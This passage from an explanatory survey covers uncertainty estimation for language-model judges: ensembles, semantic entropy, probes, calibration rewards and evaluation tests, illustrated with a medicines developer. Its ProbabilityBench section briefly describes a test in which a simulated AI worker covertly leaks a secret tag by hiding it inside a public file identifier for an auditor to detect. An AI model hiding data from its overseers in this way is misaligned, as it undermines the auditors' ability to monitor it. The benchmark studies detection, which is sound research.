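Asghari and colleagues used the variance between members to choose which pairs of responses to label. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, disagreement was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and highest for "positive" and "Neutral". This is sensible, but the team mainly evaluated the design by how few labels it needed, which is only indirect evidence about its uncertainty estimates. The heads also have the same limitation as a last-layer Laplace approximation. If the backbone gives a new drug the same embedding as an old one, each of the 100 members will give the same output for both drugs.

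### When the versions share a pretrained model

Adapters, last-layer Laplace and epistemic heads all start from a single pretrained language model, so their versions have most of their history in common. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement this removes. They trained small models that predict text one character at a time, with up to about 170 million parameters. Some pairs of models were independent from the start. Others shared the first part of training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. As their measure of disagreement, the researchers used the reduction in loss from averaging the two models' predictions. The results fit a simple formula:

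share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Two models that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than independent models would. If they separate with a tenth of training left, the formula predicts that they disagree 82% less.

Adapters did even worse. Pairs of adapters trained from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs trained from there with all parameters updated. Combined with the formula, this means that the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. This is a severe test because both branches continued with ordinary pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a new task could make adapters disagree more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a study of classification tasks that found adapter ensembles suitably diverse, though it used a different baseline.

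Developers can try to make the members of an ensemble disagree more. *POETS* (2026) increased disagreement in an adapter ensemble by raising the rank from 16 to 256, and also gave each member its own random weights for the training examples. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded disagreement directly. It rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the individual models got worse by almost the same amount, so averaging them gained almost nothing. They rewarded disagreement on the training text, where the data already determine many of the predictions. Fixed prior heads have a better rationale, because training can cancel their effect wherever there are labels.

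More diverse fine-tuning will not reveal an error that every version inherited from the pretrained model. If the pretraining text gave an outdated maximum dose for a drug, ten adapters may all output that dose with high confidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty invisible to the ensemble.

### Epistemic uncertainty collapse

Disagreement also tends to shrink as models grow. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse, and explains it through ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

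Take four versions of the medicines judge that give answer B probabilities of 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. The epistemic part is 0.92 bits, as before. Now group them into two pairs, each with one 0.99 and one 0.01, and treat each pair's average as a single prediction. Both pairs predict 0.5, so the disagreement between them is zero. The original 0.92 bits are still there, but inside the pairs:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups

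As the groups get larger, each group's average approaches the average over all possible versions, and the first term on the right goes to zero. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Larger groups disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. Their disagreement was also somewhat less useful for telling these unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

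Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network acts as an implicit ensemble because its layers average over many internal units. Several such networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their random start, but Kirsch calls the connection to this mathematical result speculative. In an experiment with simple networks trained to read handwritten digits, wider networks had similar accuracy but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. They were still slightly better at telling the clothing from the digits, so disagreement can fall while its ranking of inputs remains useful.

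If the hypothesis is right, the hidden disagreement should be recoverable. Kirsch searched one wide digit-classification network for ten sub-networks that used different parts of it and still classified digits accurately. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks, but their combined uncertainty was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's.

Kirsch also divided pretrained photograph classifiers into sub-models that each looked at part of the image. For one family of classifiers, disagreement between the sub-models identified reliable predictions better than the original model's uncertainty did, but calibration was worse. Much of the advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. Kirsch calls these results "mixed but promising" and does not claim they prove the hypothesis. The experiments used vision models, simple networks and random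 forests, but no language models.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the missing evidence for language models. Across several families of public models, their fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in parameters cuts disagreement by 24% to 37% and the error that disagreement doesn't reveal by 42% to 53%. As models get larger, disagreement therefore reveals a growing share of what they have left to learn, though how fast that share grows depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is in principle. The safest conclusion for a developer is that an alarm threshold chosen for a small judge needs to be set again for a larger one.

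### Results for language models on unfamiliar data

Until recently, most tests of Bayesian adapters used multiple-choice questions similar to the training questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports such tests of one adapter, which had the highest accuracy on five of six commonsense benchmarks and the best calibration on two. Samplawski and colleagues object that fine-tuning hardly improves the base model on many of these benchmarks, so the scores reveal little about what the model learned or failed to learn. They added harder tasks and a simple baseline, temperature scaling.

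The table shows expected calibration error (lower is better) in two of their experiments. In the first, Qwen3-14B learned a commonsense task from either 160 or 10,234 questions. In the second, Qwen3-0.6B learned from elementary science questions and then answered questions in five other subjects, including physics and mathematics. The last column is the average over those five subjects.

| Method | 160 questions | 10,234 questions | Science (familiar) | Other subjects (unfamiliar) |
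|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Laplace | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| TFB | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| ScalaBL | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| BLoB | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The choice of method matters much less when there is plenty of training data. With little data, BLoB and ScalaBL are far better calibrated than the adapter ensemble, even though the ensemble takes more compute to train. Every method got worse on the unfamiliar subjects, and BLoB's error almost tripled.

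Temperature scaling did as well as the best Bayesian methods, but it had an advantage in the first experiment, where the researchers fitted it on a validation set of 30,164 questions. A developer with 160 labels has far less data, although temperature scaling fits only one number and can do so with far fewer questions. More importantly for choosing what to label, it adjusts the probabilities of one model and so doesn't measure disagreement between versions, which means it cannot separate answer A from answer B.

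In another test, the researchers added heavy noise to medical scans and examined the questions a vision-language model got wrong. The ordinary model was still confident on these questions, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace were much less confident. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The test measured total uncertainty, so it does not show that the methods can distinguish ignorance from ambiguity.

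The most direct evidence that models disagree more on what they haven't learned comes from separately trained models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that these models disagreed more on chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and formal proofs than on web text, sometimes several times as much. They also estimated how much each model still had to learn about a passage by comparing its predictions with those of a stronger model. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted this estimate better than a single model's entropy did.

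### Choosing by budget and access

All of these methods need access to a model's weights. A developer who can only send prompts to another company's model has to estimate uncertainty from its answers.

| What the developer can do | Reasonable choice | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run open models but not train them | Compare models of similar size from different releases | One pass per model | Differences in skill and training style also cause disagreement |
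| Add to a finished reward model | Last-layer Laplace | A small matrix and a pass over the training data | Ignores uncertainty in the rest of the network |
| Fine-tune on a few hundred labels | BLoB or ScalaBL | About ten passes per input | All draws share the pretrained model's errors |
| Train a reward model as labels arrive | Epistemic heads | Under 5% more parameters and one backbone pass | Depends on the backbone's embedding |
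| Pretrain several models | Deep ensemble | Every cost multiplied by the number of members | Errors in shared training data remain |

A developer who only wants calibrated probabilities, and can set aside labeled data for validation, should try temperature scaling first. Shorinwa and colleagues cite evidence that combining ensembling, data augmentation and calibration after training can make uncertainty estimates worse.

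The medicines developer scores 100,000 answers a day, so running costs matter more than training costs. Ten adapter draws per answer would take a million passes through the language model every day, while epistemic heads would take 100,000. The heads are the better starting point if the developer is training its own reward model. With money left over, it could also score a sample of the answers with a second judge, built on a different pretrained model, to look for mistakes that all the heads share.

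## Estimating uncertainty from a model's answers and internal activations

The medicines developer may have only one judge, or may only be able to send prompts to another company's model. It can still estimate uncertainty from the probabilities of the model's words, from the variation in the model's answers to a repeated question, or from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing text. Most of these methods are easier to set up than an ensemble, but they usually give total uncertainty, which Lail found to be a poor guide to what people should label.

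### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so a long answer tends to get a lower probability than an equally reliable short one. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to correct for this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report that the correction has some success in practice but little theoretical justification. The corrected score also still depends on the answer's particular wording. A model that divides its probability among fifty ways of writing "twice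 a day" will give each of them a low probability, even if nearly all of its probability is on that answer.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that their model typically reached an answer during its reasoning, which inflated the probability of the final answer's tokens. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, these probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than any other method in the comparison, with an AUROC of 0.72, but their expected calibration error was 0.36. A developer could use such probabilities to choose which answers to check, but a figure of 95% can't be read as a 95% chance that the answer is correct.

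The developer can also ask the model about its own answer. In the P(True) method, the developer asks whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the token for "true". Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler and works through any chat interface, but the percentage can be uninformative, as Lail's dice experiment showed. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC of only 0.54 before any further training.

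### Semantic entropy

If a model gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, that answer is at least not arbitrary. For multiple-choice questions, the developer can count how often repeated answers agree. Free text is harder to compare because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy handles this by measuring how much the answers vary in meaning.

The developer samples ten answers to the same question, with the usual randomness in word choice left on. A second model then groups the answers. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group when the question asks for the capital of France. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, then

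semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Suppose the medicines model answers one question about paracetamol and another about sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes named G12D as the target instead. The counts below are invented.

| | Usual dose of paracetamol | Target of sotorasib |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | The same dose in ten different wordings | "KRAS G12C" four times, "It targets KRAS G12C" twice, "KRAS G12D" three times, "KRAS G12V" once |
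| Shares by wording | 0.1 each | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Entropy over wordings | 3.32 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Shares by meaning | 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Entropy over meanings | 0 bits | 1.30 bits |

For sotorasib, the last figure is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32. Ranking the answers by entropy over wordings would send the pharmacists the paracetamol answer first, while semantic entropy correctly puts the sotorasib answer first.

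Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. The counting version needs only the text and performed about as well. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's activations.

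Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped by meaning. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method treated the dates as two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Long answers need extra steps because they contain many claims that can vary independently. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy for every question.

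Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and proposes a Bayesian estimate that requires less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the activations of a single answer.

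Semantic entropy is also a poor guide to whether an answer is acceptable. On the liver question, the medicines model's ten answers will agree, so the entropy will be zero whether or not the model should have answered. To estimate uncertainty about acceptability, the developer would have to sample the judge's verdicts instead.

### Attempts to isolate the epistemic part

Unlike the outputs of an ensemble, ten answers from one model all come from the same probability distribution. The average prediction in the entropy formula therefore equals each individual prediction, so the epistemic part is zero by construction. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, and semantic entropy can be high either because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because an ambiguous question has several good answers.

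Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from a different definition, which needs only one model. They compare the model's distribution over the next token, P, with the distribution P* of an ideal model that has nothing left to learn:

total uncertainty = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The first term is the entropy of the ideal model's prediction and counts as aleatoric. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the real model's prediction is from the ideal one and counts as epistemic. Suppose the real model gives two answers 50% each, and the total uncertainty is one bit. That bit is epistemic if the ideal model is certain of one answer, and aleatoric if the ideal model is also split evenly. This definition correctly handles a case that an ensemble gets wrong, where every version of the model predicts 50% because it has not learned the answer.

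The ideal model is unavailable, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it with the same model given the best possible prompt. They prove that, under this approximation, the epistemic term is at most 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖, where h and h* are the last-layer activations of the real and ideal models and W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. The distance between h and h* is also unknown. For questions about a supplied document, they hypothesize that it comes mainly from three features: reliance on the document, understanding of it, and honesty.

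To find the direction of the first feature, they run the model on the same answer twice, once with the instruction "look at the context" and once with "use your own knowledge", and subtract one set of activations from the other. They repeat this for many examples and take the main direction of the differences. The final score is a weighted sum of the model's activations along the three directions, with weights fitted to 256 answers labeled correct or wrong.

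On three sets of document questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, the method had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.78 and 0.74, compared with 0.67, 0.69 and 0.72 for semantic entropy with five samples. It did much worse than semantic entropy when Mistral-7B answered questions about long stories (0.65 against 0.75), perhaps because some stories exceeded that model's context window.

The score predicts errors well, but these results do not show that it measures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers used correctness both to fit the weights and to test the score, and did not check that the score stays low when a question has several right answers. Lail's dice allowed that kind of check because the true randomness was known. The approximation also leaves out any ignorance that better prompting could not remove, such as ignorance about a drug approved after training.

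In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) estimate whether a model can answer a question before it writes anything. Their prompt asks the model whether it can answer accurately, and they read the probability of "Yes" at every layer and at the last few tokens of the prompt. They average these probabilities, giving most weight to the last layer and token. The average AUROC over two sets of factual questions and one of school mathematics was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 0.67 for one with 14 billion.

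The method's big advantage is speed. On the mathematics questions, it took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.67, while semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds and reached 0.60. Screening the developer's 100,000 daily questions would therefore take about eight hours of computing, compared with 176 days for semantic entropy. Chen and colleagues say the uncertainty they target is mostly epistemic. This is plausible only because they chose questions with one clear answer, which left little aleatoric uncertainty in their data.

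### Probes and their transfer between tasks

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The developer collects labeled answers, records the activations behind each one, and trains the probe to predict the label. What the probe measures therefore depends on the labels. Most researchers label answers for factual correctness, but the medicines developer could use the pharmacists' verdicts to estimate acceptability, if the activations contain the relevant information.

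*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of input for probes on seven question sets. Simple linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same set. Most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels, which is about half a day's work for the developer's pharmacists. Asking the model to add a one-sentence explanation generally made the probes less accurate, and longer reasoning only partly restored their accuracy.

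The probes performed clearly worse when Srey and colleagues tested them on other question sets, especially if the type of task also changed. More complex probes generally transferred worse than linear ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe trained on mathematics answers had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics and 0.53 on other subjects. A whole language model fine-tuned as a classifier for the same purpose fell from 0.78 to 0.55, which is close to guessing.

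Srey and colleagues found that summary statistics, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, kept more of their accuracy on new kinds of data than raw activations did. They also trained probes only on short benchmark questions and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities and films. These probes were competitive with ones trained on a limited number of labels from the new texts, although results varied. They are a reasonable starting point for a developer who has no labels yet, but they need retesting when users start submitting different kinds of text, such as blood test results.

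### How models represent and express doubt

A model's activations can contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* distinguishes four places to measure uncertainty: the updates that each component of the network makes, the resulting activations, the token probabilities, and the meanings of sampled answers. Each is computed from the one before, so each step can lose information but not add it. In an illustration with a very small model, the sampled answers to a mathematics question gave the same wrong result, but the activations were close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

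In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in reasoning models. They collected words that express doubt or certainty and sorted them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then calculated which internal activations would make the model more likely to produce each word, and subtracted the activations for certainty words from those for doubt words to get one direction per category. Pushing the model's activations along these directions could make it hesitate even on simple questions, which shows that the directions affect its behavior rather than merely accompanying errors.

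Braun and colleagues multiply the strength of doubt at the end of the reasoning by the reasoning's average token entropy. Across three models and four benchmarks, this score predicted errors better than established methods and transferred more reliably than methods trained on correctness labels. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and many uncertainty scores partly measure length, but the advantage remained when the researchers controlled for length. The categories might eventually help to separate ignorance from ambiguity, but the error-prediction results do not test this.

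Hedging words such as "probably" are a much rougher guide to a model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models on 11 question sets. It defined a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of resampled answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this confidence over the sentences containing each hedging phrase. Within one question set, a phrase's average predicted the confidence of new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across question sets, the error rose to 0.12–0.29.

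The phrases also covered a narrow range of confidence. Most models seemed to rank them consistently across tasks, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan removed it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A developer can learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

### Training for calibrated confidence

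Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for miscalibrated confidence. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states, then

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

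Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being correct. As with the reward that Li and colleagues gave their judges, the average reward is highest when the stated probability *q* is honest (*q* = *p*), and here that maximum is *p*². Because *p*² increases with *p*, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30%, and −0.4 if it states 100%.

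This property might not hold with a different penalty. With the logarithmic score, an answer given with an honest 30% confidence would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on that dataset and six other question sets. The table gives results based on the model's stated confidence, except in the third row, which uses a separate classifier's confidence estimate.

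| Training | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness, plus classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reasoning training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 40% to 63% but made the model's stated confidence useless for ranking answers. The resulting calibration errors match those of a model that always claims 100% confidence. The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and produced the only stated confidence in the table that ranked answers much better than chance, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence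 to answers that contradicted each other.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that this kind of training is also limited because it learns only from confidence values the model already produces. If a model almost always states 90% or 95%, it will rarely state 40%, so training will rarely reward that value. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to use the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

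*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence before reasoning was 0.89, both for questions it went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 0.65 for correct answers and 0.50 for wrong ones. This suggests that on hard questions, an estimate made before the answer may miss most of the useful information, even if it takes little compute.

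More reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), asking reasoning models to examine their own chains of thought generally improved calibration but made Claude more overconfident. Damani and colleagues found that prompting the ordinary reasoning model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of their improvement came from the reward.

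Reasoning training also makes models express doubt more often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 chains of thought from 15 models and found that expressions of doubt often did not predict whether the answer was correct, and sometimes predicted it in the wrong direction.

### Models that are consistently wrong

Like an ensemble of adapters, these methods can miss an error learned from the pretraining text, such as an outdated maximum dose. If all ten answers give that dose, the semantic entropy will be zero, the token probabilities will probably be high, and the model will probably confirm the answer when asked. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help with systematic errors like this.

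A model can even be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and put them in new prompts, such as ordinary requests for help. Depending on the model and prompt, 4% to 14% of the answers were now wrong. The researchers measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. On average, 9% to 43% of these errors came with high certainty, even with a strict threshold. The problem persisted in models trained to follow instructions and in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model.

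Probes caught more of these confident errors than certainty-based methods, and Simhi and colleagues improved the probes slightly by including more such errors in the training data. Probes can do this because their training labels contain information that the model's own answers do not. Labels also provide such information when a model is trained for calibrated confidence. But a probe can learn to recognise the outdated dose only if a pharmacist has already rejected similar answers, and a developer who sends pharmacists only the answers with the highest semantic entropy will never collect those labels.

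## Testing an uncertainty estimate before relying on it

An uncertainty estimate that worked in a published experiment may fail on the medicines developer's data, so the developer should test it before using it to decide how pharmacists spend their time. For the test, the developer needs to pick answers at random, get pharmacists' verdicts on them, and keep them out of training. If the developer picked only answers with high estimated uncertainty, the set would contain none of the judge's confident errors.

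### Calibration error, scoring rules and ranking

The simplest test is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct in bin − average confidence in bin|

A judge that says 0.9 every time, and is right that often, passes this test perfectly even though it cannot rank the answers.

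The second test is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose average is lowest when the judge gives the true probabilities. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the judge's probability that a pharmacist will accept the answer and *y* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the actual verdict). It penalizes confident errors much more heavily, and becomes infinite if a pharmacist rejects even one answer that the judge gave a 100% probability of acceptance.

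The third test is AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen rejected one. The table shows the results of all three tests for hypothetical judges scoring the same 1,000 answers, of which pharmacists accept 900.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Bad answers among the 200 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
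| Constant | 0.9 for all | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 | About 20 |
| Informative | 0.975 for 800 (780 acceptable), 0.6 for 200 (120 acceptable) | 0 | 0.068 | 0.83 | 80 |
| Overconfident | 1.0 for the same 800, 0.9 for the same 200 | 0.08 | 0.086 | 0.83 | 80 |

The constant judge has a lower calibration error than the overconfident one, even though the overconfident one finds four times as many bad answers. Temperature scaling can usually correct overconfidence, but a constant judge still gives every answer the same confidence after scaling, so it cannot rank them.

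Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three uncertainty estimates on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model's answers to 1,500 short factual questions. The model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.56, P(True) had 0.70 and 0.60, and agreement among 16 sampled answers had 0.25 and 0.83. Their calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging.

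Matta and colleagues also tested whether the estimates follow the rules of probability. A question such as "Where was the discoverer of penicillin born?" takes two steps to answer, so a model should be no more confident about it than about "Where was Alexander Fleming born?". The agreement-based estimate broke this rule on 31% of questions. Stated confidence seldom broke it, but only because it was close to 100% on almost every question. An estimate can therefore rank answers well even if developers can't safely multiply it or compare it across questions as a probability.

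Some researchers use the prediction–rejection ratio instead of AUROC. They discard answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measure how much the average quality of the rest improves. The ratio is 0 if discarding by uncertainty works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes every bad answer first.

### Comparing epistemic uncertainty with actual error

These three tests need only one verdict per answer, but they cannot show whether the epistemic part of an estimate is any good. If half of all pharmacists would accept a blunt answer, a single verdict will look like an error half the time, however much the judge knows. The fourth test therefore compares the epistemic estimate with the distance between the judge's probability and the true one. The developer ranks the answers by each and computes Spearman's correlation:

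ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between an answer's two ranks and *n* is the number of answers. The result is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that the uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of reward models correlated only weakly with error.

Estimating the true probability takes many verdicts. If 60% of pharmacists would accept an answer, an estimate from twenty verdicts still has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and collecting twenty for each of 100 answers would use four days of the developer's budget. Researchers can avoid this work by inventing tasks in which they know the probabilities, as Lail did with dice.

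*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has three such tasks: predicting peer review decisions, predicting loan defaults and auditing an AI worker for leaks. In the leak task, the worker has a secret one-letter tag and writes a 16-letter identifier into a public file name. Half the time, it hides the tag at a fixed position in the identifier. Suppose an auditor knows only that the tag is one of eight letters, and sees one of those eight at that position. An honest worker's random identifier would have one of them there 8 times in 26, so Bayes' rule puts the probability of a leak at 26 / (26 + 8), or 76.5%. The models state a probability after reading a written description of the case and labeled examples of other cases, without being given the rule.

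Dai and colleagues know the true probability for each case, so they can subtract the unavoidable part of a model's log loss. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the stated probabilities from the true ones. On real data, a developer can measure only the total log loss.

Of the 16 models compared, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two tasks. More examples sometimes made the estimates worse. With 50 labeled peer reviews instead of none, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence rose from 0.199 to 0.411, while the divergence of Jev, a model built for making decisions, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The benchmark evaluates the probabilities that models state, not separate epistemic estimates, but a developer could use its exact answers to run the correlation test.

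Dai and colleagues also used the known probabilities to check an evaluation measure, the largest calibration error estimated across dozens of overlapping groups of cases. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size they tried, because each group's estimate is noisy and the measure keeps only the largest error. A developer who checks calibration separately for every drug should therefore expect the worst result to look bad even if the model is well calibrated.

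### Repeating the tests on shifted data

A judge is calibrated only for a particular mix of inputs. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case where we keep only the questions a model got wrong. Any confidence above zero is then too high, even if the model was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

The developer should therefore repeat all four tests on whole topics that it left out of training and calibration, such as a newly approved drug or questions with pasted blood test results. Splitting the existing answers at random would put the same topics on both sides, so the tests would not show how much worse the estimate can get on unfamiliar ones. BLoB's calibration error, for example, nearly tripled on unfamiliar subjects.

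Held-out topics usually have few labels. With 100 verdicts and an acceptance rate of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by three percentage points, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of a real difference. Comparing average uncertainty on old and new topics is more informative. If the judge makes more errors on the new drug but its uncertainty is no higher, the estimate does not reflect the shift.

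### Questions with more than one good answer

Most published results come from question sets such as TriviaQA, whose trivia questions researchers usually treat as having one right answer each. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show mathematically why such sets make uncertainty estimates look better than they are. They count the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution as epistemic uncertainty, much as Bakman and colleagues do. When only one answer is right, this equals −log(probability of the right answer). If the model spreads its probability widely, the right answer can't have much of it, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, that answer is usually right, provided the model is accurate on average.

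Neither argument works for questions with several reasonable answers, such as "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" When a model spreads its probability over several drugs, the spread may correctly reflect the options or may be a guess. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based on the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Ensembles have a similar problem. If three models are each certain of a different drug, they disagree as much as possible, but their average prediction is exactly right if the three drugs are equally likely answers.

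To measure the effect, the researchers used two existing sets of questions with several valid answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated the true distribution from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the chance that an estimate correctly picks the more uncertain of two questions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the six models, or the six rows of results for the ensemble.

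| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many estimates ranked the model's knowledge in the wrong direction. But the test is stricter than some uses require. By the Wikipedia counts, a model asked to name one part of the "fire triangle" should say heat 35% of the time, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%. The test's definition therefore assigns high epistemic uncertainty to a model that always says oxygen, even though that answer is correct and the developer would have no reason to send it to an expert.

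In *Why Don't You Know?* (April 2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues scored the answers themselves and found a smaller but still substantial loss. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. People checked every question. The researchers then ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The table gives prediction–rejection ratios averaged over the five models.

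| Method | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |

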